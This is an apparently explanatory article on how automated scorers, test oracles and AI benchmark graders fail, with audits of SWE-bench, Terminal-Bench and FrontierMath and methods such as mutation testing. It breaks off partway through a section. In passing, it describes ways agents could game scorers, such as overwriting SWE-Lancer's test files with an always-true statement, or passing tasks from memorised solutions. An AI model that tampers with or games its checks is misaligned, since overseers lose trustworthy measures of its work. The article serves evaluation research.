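# Validating automated scorers and test oracles, and stopping rules for automated evaluation

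## What an automated scorer is and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated scorer is a program or model that decides whether a piece of work passes, or what mark it gets, without a human deciding the individual case. Examples include a set of unit tests that runs a student's program, a script that compares the answer to a maths problem with a key, a checker that goes through a formal proof line by line, an engine that grades school essays, and a large language model instructed to rate someone else's output (an LLM judge). Scorers produce many of the figures in tables that compare AI systems. AI developers also use them in training, where the verdict becomes the reward that a model learns to obtain. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of what goes wrong with scorers used in training, starting from the observation that a scorer is itself a program, sometimes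 another model, and can fail in its own ways.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains testing with a function called isLeapYear. Multiples of 4 are leap years, except that a century year counts only if it is a multiple of 400, so 2000 and 2024 are leap years and 1900 is not. Suppose a user reports that the function wrongly returns true for 1900, and an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) submits a patch. The harness, meaning the code around the scorer, makes a clean copy of the project, applies the patch, runs the tests and collects their output. The tests call the function with 2023, 2024 and 1900 and compare the results with false, true and false. They also call it with −4 and check for one exact error message. If everything matches, the verdict is pass.

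One patch might implement the full rule and pass. A second might add the exception for centuries but omit the 400-year clause. It would get 2000 wrong but still pass, because no test checks that year. A third might be right about every year but fail because it words its error message slightly differently.

### The oracle problem

Software testers have studied this situation for decades. They use the term "test oracle", which William Howden introduced in 1978, for a scorer that decides whether a program behaved correctly on a test. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a partial function that takes a sequence of test activities (what the tester did to the system and what the tester observed) and returns true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may give no verdict on some behaviour, which is different from a fail. They also allow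 a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1.

*A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes an oracle as predicting the expected outcome and comparing that prediction with what the program did. Either step can go wrong on its own. Someone testing a leap-year function could wrongly write down "true" as the expected result for 1900, or someone could compare error messages letter by letter when matching their meaning would be enough.

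Both jobs assume that somebody knows the right answer. Elaine Weyuker wrote in 1982 about software for which nobody does: "Programs which were written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Patel and Hierons give machine-learning algorithms as an example, since their purpose is to find out something new. Barr and colleagues use the term "oracle problem" more broadly, to mean the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for any given input. Their definition includes cases where a person could work out the answer, but doing so for thousands of tests would take too much work. Such cases are common in AI evaluation. An engineer can review one patch, but reviewing every patch from every run of every model is impractical, so evaluators use an automated scorer.

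### Four kinds of oracle, and where today's scorers fit

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from. A *specified* oracle takes it from a specification, ideally a formal one. Their example is a stack, a pile of items where only the top one is accessible. If a program pushes an item onto a stack that isn't full and then pops it off, the result must match the original stack. The oracle performs both operations, compares the result with the original, and reports any difference. An assertion, a true-or-false condition that a programmer puts in the code, is also a small specification.

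A *derived* oracle uses other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, or a second version by an independent team (a pseudo-oracle). It can also use a relation that must hold between several runs. For example, if a program computes e^x, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and a tester can check that without knowing the correct value of either. An *implicit* oracle checks for behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash or a buffer overflow. But a crash may be what the user wants from a tool designed to provoke crashes. When none of these oracles is available, a tester acts as the *human* oracle by looking at the output and deciding whether it is correct.

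Current AI scorers roughly fit this scheme. A proof checker is the clearest example of a specified oracle. The specification is the theorem, written in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker verifies that the proof establishes it. An exact-match checker also uses a specification, but one that covers a single input, since the key gives the required answer to one question. If another model produced the key, the checker is closer to a pseudo-oracle, and that model's mistakes carry over into the scores.

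Unit tests look like specified oracles because they consist of assertions, but whether they are depends on where the expected values come from. In the leap-year tests, they come from the calendar rule. A developer can also get them by running the existing code and recording its output, in which case any wrong outputs become expected values. For this reason, Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies of test oracles that involve language models, class existing tests as derived from the implementation. They add that this is a rule for sorting studies, and that tests can also contain independent requirements.

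An LLM judge has no fixed place in the scheme because, as Mughal and Bilal point out, "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced but not what it is based on. A judge that reads a written requirement works as a specified oracle. One that applies criteria a person supplied for the occasion is closer to a human oracle. A judge that sees only the question and the answer relies on what the model learned in training, and the older survey has no category for that. Just over half of the 83 studies reached their verdicts with no specification. Mughal and Bilal think the source of a verdict limits how far anyone should trust it. The source seems the right thing to ask about first, but a faulty specification can do worse than a well-tested reference program, and Mughal and Bilal are clear that their ordering is conceptual and that they did not measure error rates.

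### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

A scorer that returns pass or fail can be wrong in two ways. A *wrong acceptance* passes incorrect work, like the patch that forgets the 400-year clause. A *wrong rejection* fails correct work, like the patch with the unexpected wording, provided that nobody had asked for the exact wording the scorer expected.

Two numbers describe how often this happens. Let *a* be the share of correct work that the scorer accepts, and *b* the share of wrong work that it accepts. A perfect scorer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A scorer that accepts everything also has *a* = 1, but its *b* is 1, so a high *a* alone doesn't show that a scorer can distinguish correct work from wrong work.

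Wrong rejections tend to come from a comparison that is too strict. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, describe an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although that is precise enough for the application. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a similar example from language models solving maths problems, where a checker rejects 0.028672 because the answer key has the equivalent fraction 448/15625.

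Wrong acceptances tend to happen when a test checks too little. In *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, Baral and Offutt give the example of a faulty program that misspells the name Anita Borg as "Anita Borgg". A test that compares the full name catches the error, but one that compares only the first name passes, and Baral and Offutt call such a test blind. They list four conditions for a test to report a fault: the test must reach the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong internal value, that value must affect the output, and the assertion must check that part of the output. If any condition is not met, the result is a wrong acceptance. The leap-year test for 1900 does not meet the second condition, because it runs the faulty line but the line happens to give the right answer for that year.

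Experience doesn't obviously protect against this. In the preliminary study that Baral and Offutt report, 93 tests made a faulty program produce wrong output, but 28 of them passed anyway. Full-time software testers wrote 17 of the 93, and 9 of those 17 missed the failure. That was the worst rate of any group, though the numbers are too small to conclude much about professionals. Defects in assertions are also hard to spot by reading. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019) asked developers whether an assertion was too strict, too lax or neither. The developers were right 29% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among three options.

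Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Baral and Offutt, and Gupta and Joshi, use it for wrong work that passes. Jahangirova and colleagues use it for correct behaviour that fails, because they think of the oracle as an alarm and of a positive as the alarm going off. Each usage makes sense in its own literature, but a reader who carries a rate from one to the other will confuse the two errors. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* avoids this by calling the first error "the miss" and the second "the false alarm".

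"Sound" and "complete" are also used inconsistently. Staats and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct (no wrong acceptances) and complete if it passes everything correct (no wrong rejections). Barr and colleagues use the same definitions. In conformance testing theory, however, a test suite is sound if no correct implementation fails it, which Staats and colleagues call completeness.

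Readers also need to check the denominator of a published error rate. For 500 answers to maths problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports 52 wrong rejections and no wrong acceptances by a rule-based checker, and 81 wrong rejections and 168 wrong acceptances by an LLM judge. The paper gives the judge's wrong acceptances as 33.6% of all 500 answers, but b is the share of *wrong* answers that the scorer accepts. The judge rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and b was at least 168/419, or 40%.

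### Scorer, harness or task statement

A bad verdict can come from the scorer or from the harness that runs it. Gupta and Joshi list four places where errors enter: the reference labels; answer extraction and configuration; the checker, test suite or judge itself; and any access that lets the system under test tamper with the checking. A bad answer key or a missing test for the year 2000 is a defect of the scorer, while problems with extraction, configuration and access mostly belong to the harness. In the leap-year case, the harness might apply the patch to the wrong copy of the project, stop the run before the tests finish, or leave the test file where the agent can edit it. Any of these would make the verdict unreliable, even if the tests had no defects.

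The two kinds of defect can look the same from outside. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of checkers for maths answers, tested them on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. One checker accepted all of the 87.3% that it could parse and returned no verdict on the rest. Someone who saw only the overall failure rate might loosen the comparison rules, which would not have fixed any of these failures. The audit also found a fault in comparison rules that only wrong answers reveal. An answer of 10,001 passed where the key had 10,000, because the tolerance was relative to the size of the number.

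A defect in the task statement is a separate problem, in which the scorer checks one thing and the instructions ask for another. The patch that failed over its error message was rightly rejected if the bug report specified the wording. If the report never mentioned it, a correct reading of the task leads to a fail, and the fix is to add the wording to the report or drop it from the tests. Formal proofs have the same weakness. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but as Gupta and Joshi note, this does not guarantee that the statement captures the intended problem.

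### How many of the passes are correct

Someone who reads a list of passes usually wants to know how many of them to believe. That depends on a and b, and also on how much of the work was correct to begin with. Call that share π. Out of N attempts, πN are correct and the scorer accepts πaN of them. The other (1 − π)N are wrong and it accepts (1 − π)bN of those. Divide the correct passes by all passes, and N cancels:

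share of passes that are correct = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

This is Bayes' rule, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the result the verifier's precision. The counts are expected values for a seemingly decent scorer, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.05, grading 1,000 attempts from systems of different strength.

| Attempts that are correct (π) | Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | All passes | Share of passes that are correct |
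|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 135 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 475 | 95% |
| 90% | 810 | 5 | 815 | 99% |

The scorer is the same in every row. For the system that gets half of its attempts right, 19 passes in 20 are correct, which is good enough for many purposes. For the system that gets a tenth right, one pass in three is wrong, and for the system that gets 1% right, most passes are wrong. The same scorer can therefore be adequate for strong systems and badly misleading for weak ones, and a reader can't tell which situation applies from a statement like "our checker wrongly accepts only 5%".

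The pass rate is also wrong, though less severely. It equals b + (a − b)π, so the system with 10% correct work scores 13.5% and the one with 50% scores 47.5%. The scorer overrates the weak system and slightly underrates the strong one, so the measured gap is 34 points instead of the true 40.

The formula is easier to use for quick estimates when written in odds. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by a/b (β/α in the paper's notation), as long as the scorer's errors don't depend on how the work was produced, both among correct work and among incorrect work. Here a/b is 18, so odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the 67% in the table.

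This also shows that when correct work is rare, reducing wrong acceptances should come first. If the developers at the 10% level eliminate wrong rejections, raising a to 1, the share of passes that are correct rises only from 67% to 69%. If they instead leave a alone and cut b from 0.05 to 0.01, it rises to 91%. To match the stronger system's 95%, they would need b to be about 0.005, or one wrong acceptance in 190 wrong attempts.

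The rates a and b are not entirely fixed properties of the scorer, as the analysis so far assumes, because they also depend on the work being scored. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so b rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Better systems apparently make more convincing mistakes. The value of a also varied, since the same verifier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Suppose a is 0.90 and half of the work is correct. With b at 0.32, 74% of passes would be correct. With b at 0.83, only 52% would be, compared with 50% if everything were accepted. The advantage that strong systems have in the table therefore holds only if b stays low on their own errors, which an estimate of b from a weaker system's output cannot establish.

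## What audits of AI benchmarks have found wrong with their scorers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scorer, and developers publish the share of tasks their systems pass. Since 2024, several groups have checked whether the passes and fails on well-known benchmarks are correct. They read the task descriptions and tests, run the reference solutions (known to be correct, so the scorer must accept them) and look at what AI systems submitted. They mostly count defective tasks and do not estimate a and b, so it matters which of the two errors each defect causes.

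### Five kinds of defect

Some tests accept only one way of writing the solution. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved bug reports and feature requests ("issues") in 12 open-source Python projects, and its tests from the code change that closed each issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original developers added but the task description never mentions. A working solution without a function of that name fails with an import error, which is a wrong rejection.

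Other tests don't check all the behaviour that the task requires, so they accept some incorrect solutions. KernelBench asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and compares their output with that of a reference program on random inputs. Those inputs varied the numbers but never the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so kernels that break on other shapes still passed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

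A wrong reference answer makes a scorer fail correct work and pass incorrect work on the same task. One of the 102 data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench tells the agent to use the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. The scorer therefore compares the output of an agent that followed the instruction with results from different data, and would pass an agent that used the wrong file. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the mismatch and attributes it to an error in the instruction, but the effect on an agent that follows the instruction is the same as that of a wrong reference answer.

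Task descriptions can also be ambiguous or incomplete. A SWE-bench task from the maths library SymPy describes one missing root in a function that solves modular equations. The original code change fixed that issue and two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fix the described issue but fail the tests for the other two, so the scorer rejects solutions that are correct for the task as written.

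A broken test environment can make scores too low or too high. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer use, and its scorer checks for particular elements on live web pages. After the websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. In a typesetting task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, a faulty build left the scorer with nothing to compare against, and it passed outputs that the repaired version rejects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

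### Three rounds of checking on SWE-bench

OpenAI knew about several of these flaws by 2024. Some tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific, some problem descriptions were too vague, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. The company had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one independently, and kept 500. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

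By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. It audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 problems to be materially flawed. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that demand one particular implementation, 18.8% had tests that check things the description leaves out, and 5.1% had other flaws.

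The 59% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them, so one would expect to find more bad tests there. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and didn't examine the other 362. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, both because of these flaws and because every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, evidently from training. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the Django version that had introduced the parameter.

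OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, with longer tasks from public and private code. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

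The 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed further, so the estimate excludes any defects among them. A LessWrong post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, reports an audit of the whole set in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That range counts only ambiguities and overly narrow tests, while OpenAI's figure also includes tests that are too lax, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

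A pass rate of 80.3% on a benchmark where only about 70% of the tasks are sound means that at least a tenth of all the tasks are broken ones that the model passed. Lax tests explain some of these passes. Where the tests enforce a hidden requirement, the model either guessed it or had seen the solution, and neither is the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Why an audit of failures finds only wrong rejections

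If the earlier scorer, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.05, grades 1,000 attempts of which half are correct, it wrongly rejects 50 and wrongly accepts 25. An auditor who correctly reviews all 525 failures will find the 50 wrong rejections but none of the 25 wrong acceptances, because those are among the passes. The auditor also can't calculate a, which requires knowing how many of the passes were correct.

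Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test result determines whether a patient's true condition gets checked, for instance when only patients with a positive scan get a biopsy. A benchmark auditor who sees only wrong rejections will propose only repairs that loosen the scorer, so scores go up after every audit. If some of the loosened tests now accept wrong work, another audit of failures won't show it.

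OpenAI's February audit selected whole problems that o3 kept failing, rather than single attempts, but the effect is much the same. Problems with lax tests are easy to pass, so they seldom end up in such a sample. Both defect types named in the audit cause correct solutions to be rejected.

To find wrong acceptances, someone has to examine work that passed. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that did this for SWE-bench Verified. It found that agents had passed 26 tasks (5.2%) without a correct patch, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead asked project maintainers to review patches that had passed.

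The SWE-Bench Pro audit looked for lax tests, and its two reviews differed most on them. The engineers chose them as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent review did so in 4.1% (about 30). One plausible reason is that reviewers can trace a failed run to the odd requirement that caused it, but a missing check causes no failure to trace. Sampling randomly from both passes and failures avoids this bias toward defects that cause failures, but it means reviewing many verdicts that turn out to be correct.

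### An agent that does nothing

Submitting work that obviously deserves to fail can also reveal wrong acceptances, with hardly any review. Zhu and colleagues did this with τ-bench, which tests whether agents can handle customer requests while following the company's rules. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The right response is to look up the rules and refuse, but the scorer counts the task as solved if the booking database ends up unchanged.

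An agent that returns an empty answer also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes every impossible task. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. A real agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the empty agent. An agent that prints the entire database does slightly better than the empty one, because another 2% of airline tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text.

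The database comparison worked as its designers intended, but an unchanged database is poor evidence that the agent understood the ticket rules. Zhu and colleagues separate two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and *outcome validity* means that the scorer reports success if and only if the task was solved. They turned both into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results. Its checks include whether random or trivial changes could match the expected end state, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether an automatic reference solver passes.

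"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied its checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In the worst case, SWE-Lancer, the test files were in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with a statement that is always true and score 100% without solving any task. Rewriting the tests would not have fixed this, because the defect was in the harness.

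### Repairs move scores more than rankings

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat it. Within months of release, its issue trackers held more than 50 open defect reports. Buchanan and colleagues gave these reports, the task files and logs of earlier runs to an AI auditor, reran the reference solutions, and left the final decisions to the maintainers. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one kind. In 16 tasks the instructions didn't match the tests, in 12 something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or website, had changed since release, and in 8 the environment or its memory or time limits were at fault.

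They then ran 19 agents on the old version and the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). No agent moved more than three places.

The formula for the measured pass rate, b + (a − b)π, shows how this can happen. If a and b are the same for every system and a is larger than b, the measured rate rises linearly with the true rate π, so a better system always gets a higher score, however bad the scorer is otherwise. Suppose the scorer rejects every answer on 30% of tasks. A system with a true rate of 90% scores 63%, and one with a true rate of 60% scores 42%. Their order is right, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 21. The Terminal-Bench results fall fairly close to such a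 line. The best fit is a new score of 2.1 plus 1.04 times the old one, so an agent at 50% would move to about 54%.

Ranks change when a defect hurts some systems more than others. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and repairing a hard task does little for an agent that couldn't have solved it anyway. The two weakest agents' scores fell slightly. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, gained over 7 points more than the fitted line predicts and climbed three places. The gains were concentrated in a few tasks. Pass rates on five of them rose from 15% or less to over 50%, which accounted for 63% of all the change on the repaired tasks. Ten of the 28 had lower pass rates after the repairs.

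The high correlation is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because the two versions share 61 tasks and their rankings were bound to be similar. Also, a ρ across 19 agents of very different strength gives little information about two agents that are a point apart.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with an automatic answer check. Mathematicians had written and vetted all the problems before release. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would go over them. Epoch released the corrected set on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which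 leaves 338. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement.

People can use a benchmark to choose the better of two clearly different systems even if its absolute scores are wrong. They need accurate scores to decide whether an agent fails rarely enough to work without review, or whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI notes that it uses such results under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. Judging whether progress has stalled also requires accurate scores. A plateau at 81% may mean that models have stopped improving if the highest possible score is 100%, but it may only reflect the benchmark's limit if that score is 84%, which is about the maximum for SWE-bench Verified if its 82 flawed problems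 rejected every solution.

Scores on a repaired benchmark still depend on how it was repaired and on the time limit. The company Z.ai had repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 earlier, and where an instruction and its test disagreed, it rewrote the instruction to state what the test checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because, they argued, spelling out the scorer's expectations gives away part of the answer. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce tasks of different difficulty. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired version ended in a timeout. When the limit was extended, a gap of about 20 points between two harnesses running the same model, GPT 5.4, mostly disappeared.

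### How automated auditors compare with experts

Expert review is slow and expensive, so several groups now use language models for the first pass. Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard prompts a model to look for contradictions among a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators then confirmed, although nine subject-matter experts had helped validate the tasks before release.

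Those 12 defects don't show how many BenchGuard misses, because the same auditing process found them. A better test is a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, for which experts had independently made revisions covering 24 separate issues. The best single model identified 13 of these issues, and five models together identified 20 for under $15.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a more active auditor that can open files, run commands and read logs of earlier runs. In the table, a defect counts as found only if the auditor identified the same cause as the experts.

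| Auditor | Benchmark and source of the known defects | Known defects found | Auditor's findings that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | BIXBench, expert revisions | 13 of 24 | 39% |
| BenchGuard, five models together | BIXBench, expert revisions | 20 of 24 | not reported |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | BIXBench, expert revisions | 15 of 24 | 50% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Terminal-Bench 2.0, maintainers' repairs | 14 of 21 | 58% |

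A single automated pass thus finds between half and two thirds of what experts found. The last column looks worse than it should, because a finding the experts didn't report may still be right. In one BIXBench task, the reference program drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not. On Terminal-Bench, Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not repaired. Wang and colleagues checked 11 of its findings on seven of those tasks and confirmed 8.

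Wang and colleagues ran a model-based auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks, from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. They reviewed 56 of the major findings by hand and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% with partial matches included. The true share of defective tasks could be a good deal lower than 25.7%, because many findings are wrong or trivial, or higher, because the auditor also misses many defects.

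Buchanan and colleagues report the most informative comparison, though it is small. They ran their workflow on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a benchmark in development, and the development team reviewed all 34 by hand. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, 12 of which were defective. The team also found defects that the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a scorer that gave varying results, and a question with two plausible answers. Finding the wrong answer or the ambiguous question takes knowledge of the subject, and comparing files won't reveal either.

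AutoTriage, a system described in *Verifying the Verifiers*, has a narrower purpose, which is to investigate failed runs and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. On a software benchmark, it reached 90% of the level of agreement between human annotators. Because it starts from failed runs, it misses runs that the scorer wrongly passed, as a human audit of failures does.

### Estimating how many defects nobody has found

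If every audit misses something, it would be useful to know how much remains. Ecologists have a method for this called capture–recapture, which they use to count animals they can't see all at once. To count fish, they catch and mark some, release them, then catch another batch later and count how many are marked.

Suppose audit A finds 30 defects in a benchmark, audit B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all defects, then its 24 are 60% of the total, and the total is 40. In general:

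estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different defects, so about 4 remain unseen.

All of this assumes that the audits are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a defect that A found than one that A missed. That's doubtful for benchmark defects, since some are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. The following made-up benchmark produces the same counts.

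| | Defects that exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to spot | 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 60 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

Here 24 defects remain unseen instead of 4. Within each row the audits are independent, so the formula gives the right answer for each row (20 and 40) but not for the total. Auditors can therefore do better by estimating each type of defect separately, but the overlaps soon get too small to rely on. If the audits had 3 hard defects in common instead of 2, the estimate for that row would drop from 40 to 27.

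Testing whether audits are independent takes more than two of them, because with only two, the three counts fit the formula either way. The five BenchGuard models individually found 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13 of the 24 known BIXBench issues. If they had missed issues independently, the five together should have missed about 1.2 of the 24, but they missed 4. The numbers are small, but they suggest that language models tend to miss the same issues, in which case capture–recapture between two of them will underestimate how many issues remain unfound.

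Real audits often violate the assumption more obviously. Z.ai's repair of Terminal-Bench corrected 11 tasks with faulty instructions, and all 11 are among the 28 that Buchanan and colleagues repaired. The formula would give 28 × 11 / 11 = 28, which would mean that no faulty tasks remain to be found. But Buchanan and colleagues deliberately included Z.ai's list, so the overlap is not evidence of how many remain. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro used the same filter, so any estimate from their counts would cover only the 286 tasks it flagged. Similarly, an estimate from two audits of failed runs would leave out wrong acceptances.

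False alarms raise the estimate instead. If all 6 defects that only B reported were false alarms, B's true count would be 18 and the estimated total would fall from 40 to 30. Auditors therefore need to confirm findings before putting them into the formula, which for automated tools again means expert review.

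## Testing a scorer with planted errors, known answers and changed inputs

An audit begins with work submitted by AI systems, so somebody has to determine which submissions are correct before judging the scorer. Testers can avoid most of this effort by giving the scorer work they already know to be right or wrong. They deliberately damage a reference solution and check whether it still passes. If the damage actually made the solution wrong, a pass is a wrong acceptance.

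### Planting errors one at a time

Software testers call this mutation testing. They start from a correct program, make one small change, run the tests, undo the change and go on to the next one. A tool usually makes the changes from a fixed list, for instance by swapping a plus for a minus, altering a constant or deleting a condition. The leap-year rule is short enough to show the whole procedure. In code it reads

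`(year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % 400 == 0`

where % gives the remainder of a division, so `year % 4 == 0` means "a multiple of 4". The table lists five changes to this line and what happens when the tests try only 2023, 2024 and 1900.

| Planted error | A year it gets wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the exception for century years | 1900 | caught |
| Replace "multiple of 4" with "not a multiple of 4" | 2023 | caught |
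| Drop the 400-year clause | 2000 | missed |
| Change 400 to 200 | 1800 | missed |
| Change 100 to 25 | none | equivalent |

The mutation score is the share of genuine errors that the tests catch:

mutation score = errors caught / (changes made − equivalent changes) = 2 / (5 − 1) = 50%

The other 50% is an estimate of b, the share of wrong work that the scorer accepts, for errors of this type. The misses also show which tests to add. Adding a test for 2000 raises the score to 75%, and then adding one for 1800 raises it to 100%.

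The last row is an *equivalent mutant*, an altered program that behaves the same as the original. A multiple of 4 is divisible by 25 exactly when it is divisible by 100, so the altered program is still right for every year, and a scorer is right to pass it. Testers who overlooked this would report a score of 40% and look for a test that raises it to 100%, though no such test exists. No algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so a person ends up judging the doubtful cases.

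### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that catch planted errors also catch real ones. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave two reasons to expect this. Competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so most real faults are small. Under the *coupling hypothesis*, tests sensitive enough to reveal every simple error should also reveal most complex ones.

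A test that catches one error can miss it when a second error cancels it out. For example, a test for the year 2000 catches a leap-year function that lacks only the 400-year clause. If the function also lacks the century exception, it gives the right answer for 2000 and passes that test, but a test for 1900 still catches the fault.

In the best-known study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. Test suites that caught more planted errors also tended to catch more real faults, and differences in how much code the tests ran did not explain this. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to planted errors of the usual kinds. They found no such link for 17%, and fixing many of those required a different algorithm.

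The argument is less certain to hold for AI scorers. A model may solve a similar problem instead of the one it was given, or it may have learned in training what the scorer rewards. In either case, its solution may not be a nearly correct one with a single small slip.

### Looking for both errors in turn

Planted errors reveal only wrong acceptances. *OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that examines assertions inside Java programs, searching first for wrong rejections and then for wrong acceptances.

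To find correct results that an assertion wrongly rejects, OASIs replaces the assertion with a branch that runs only when the assertion would fail. A test generator then searches for inputs that reach the branch. For a function that computes x − y and an assertion that the result must differ from x, the generator found x = 1057 and y = 0. The function correctly returns 1057, so the assertion is too strict. A developer has to make that judgement, because an assertion failure could also mean that the program is wrong.

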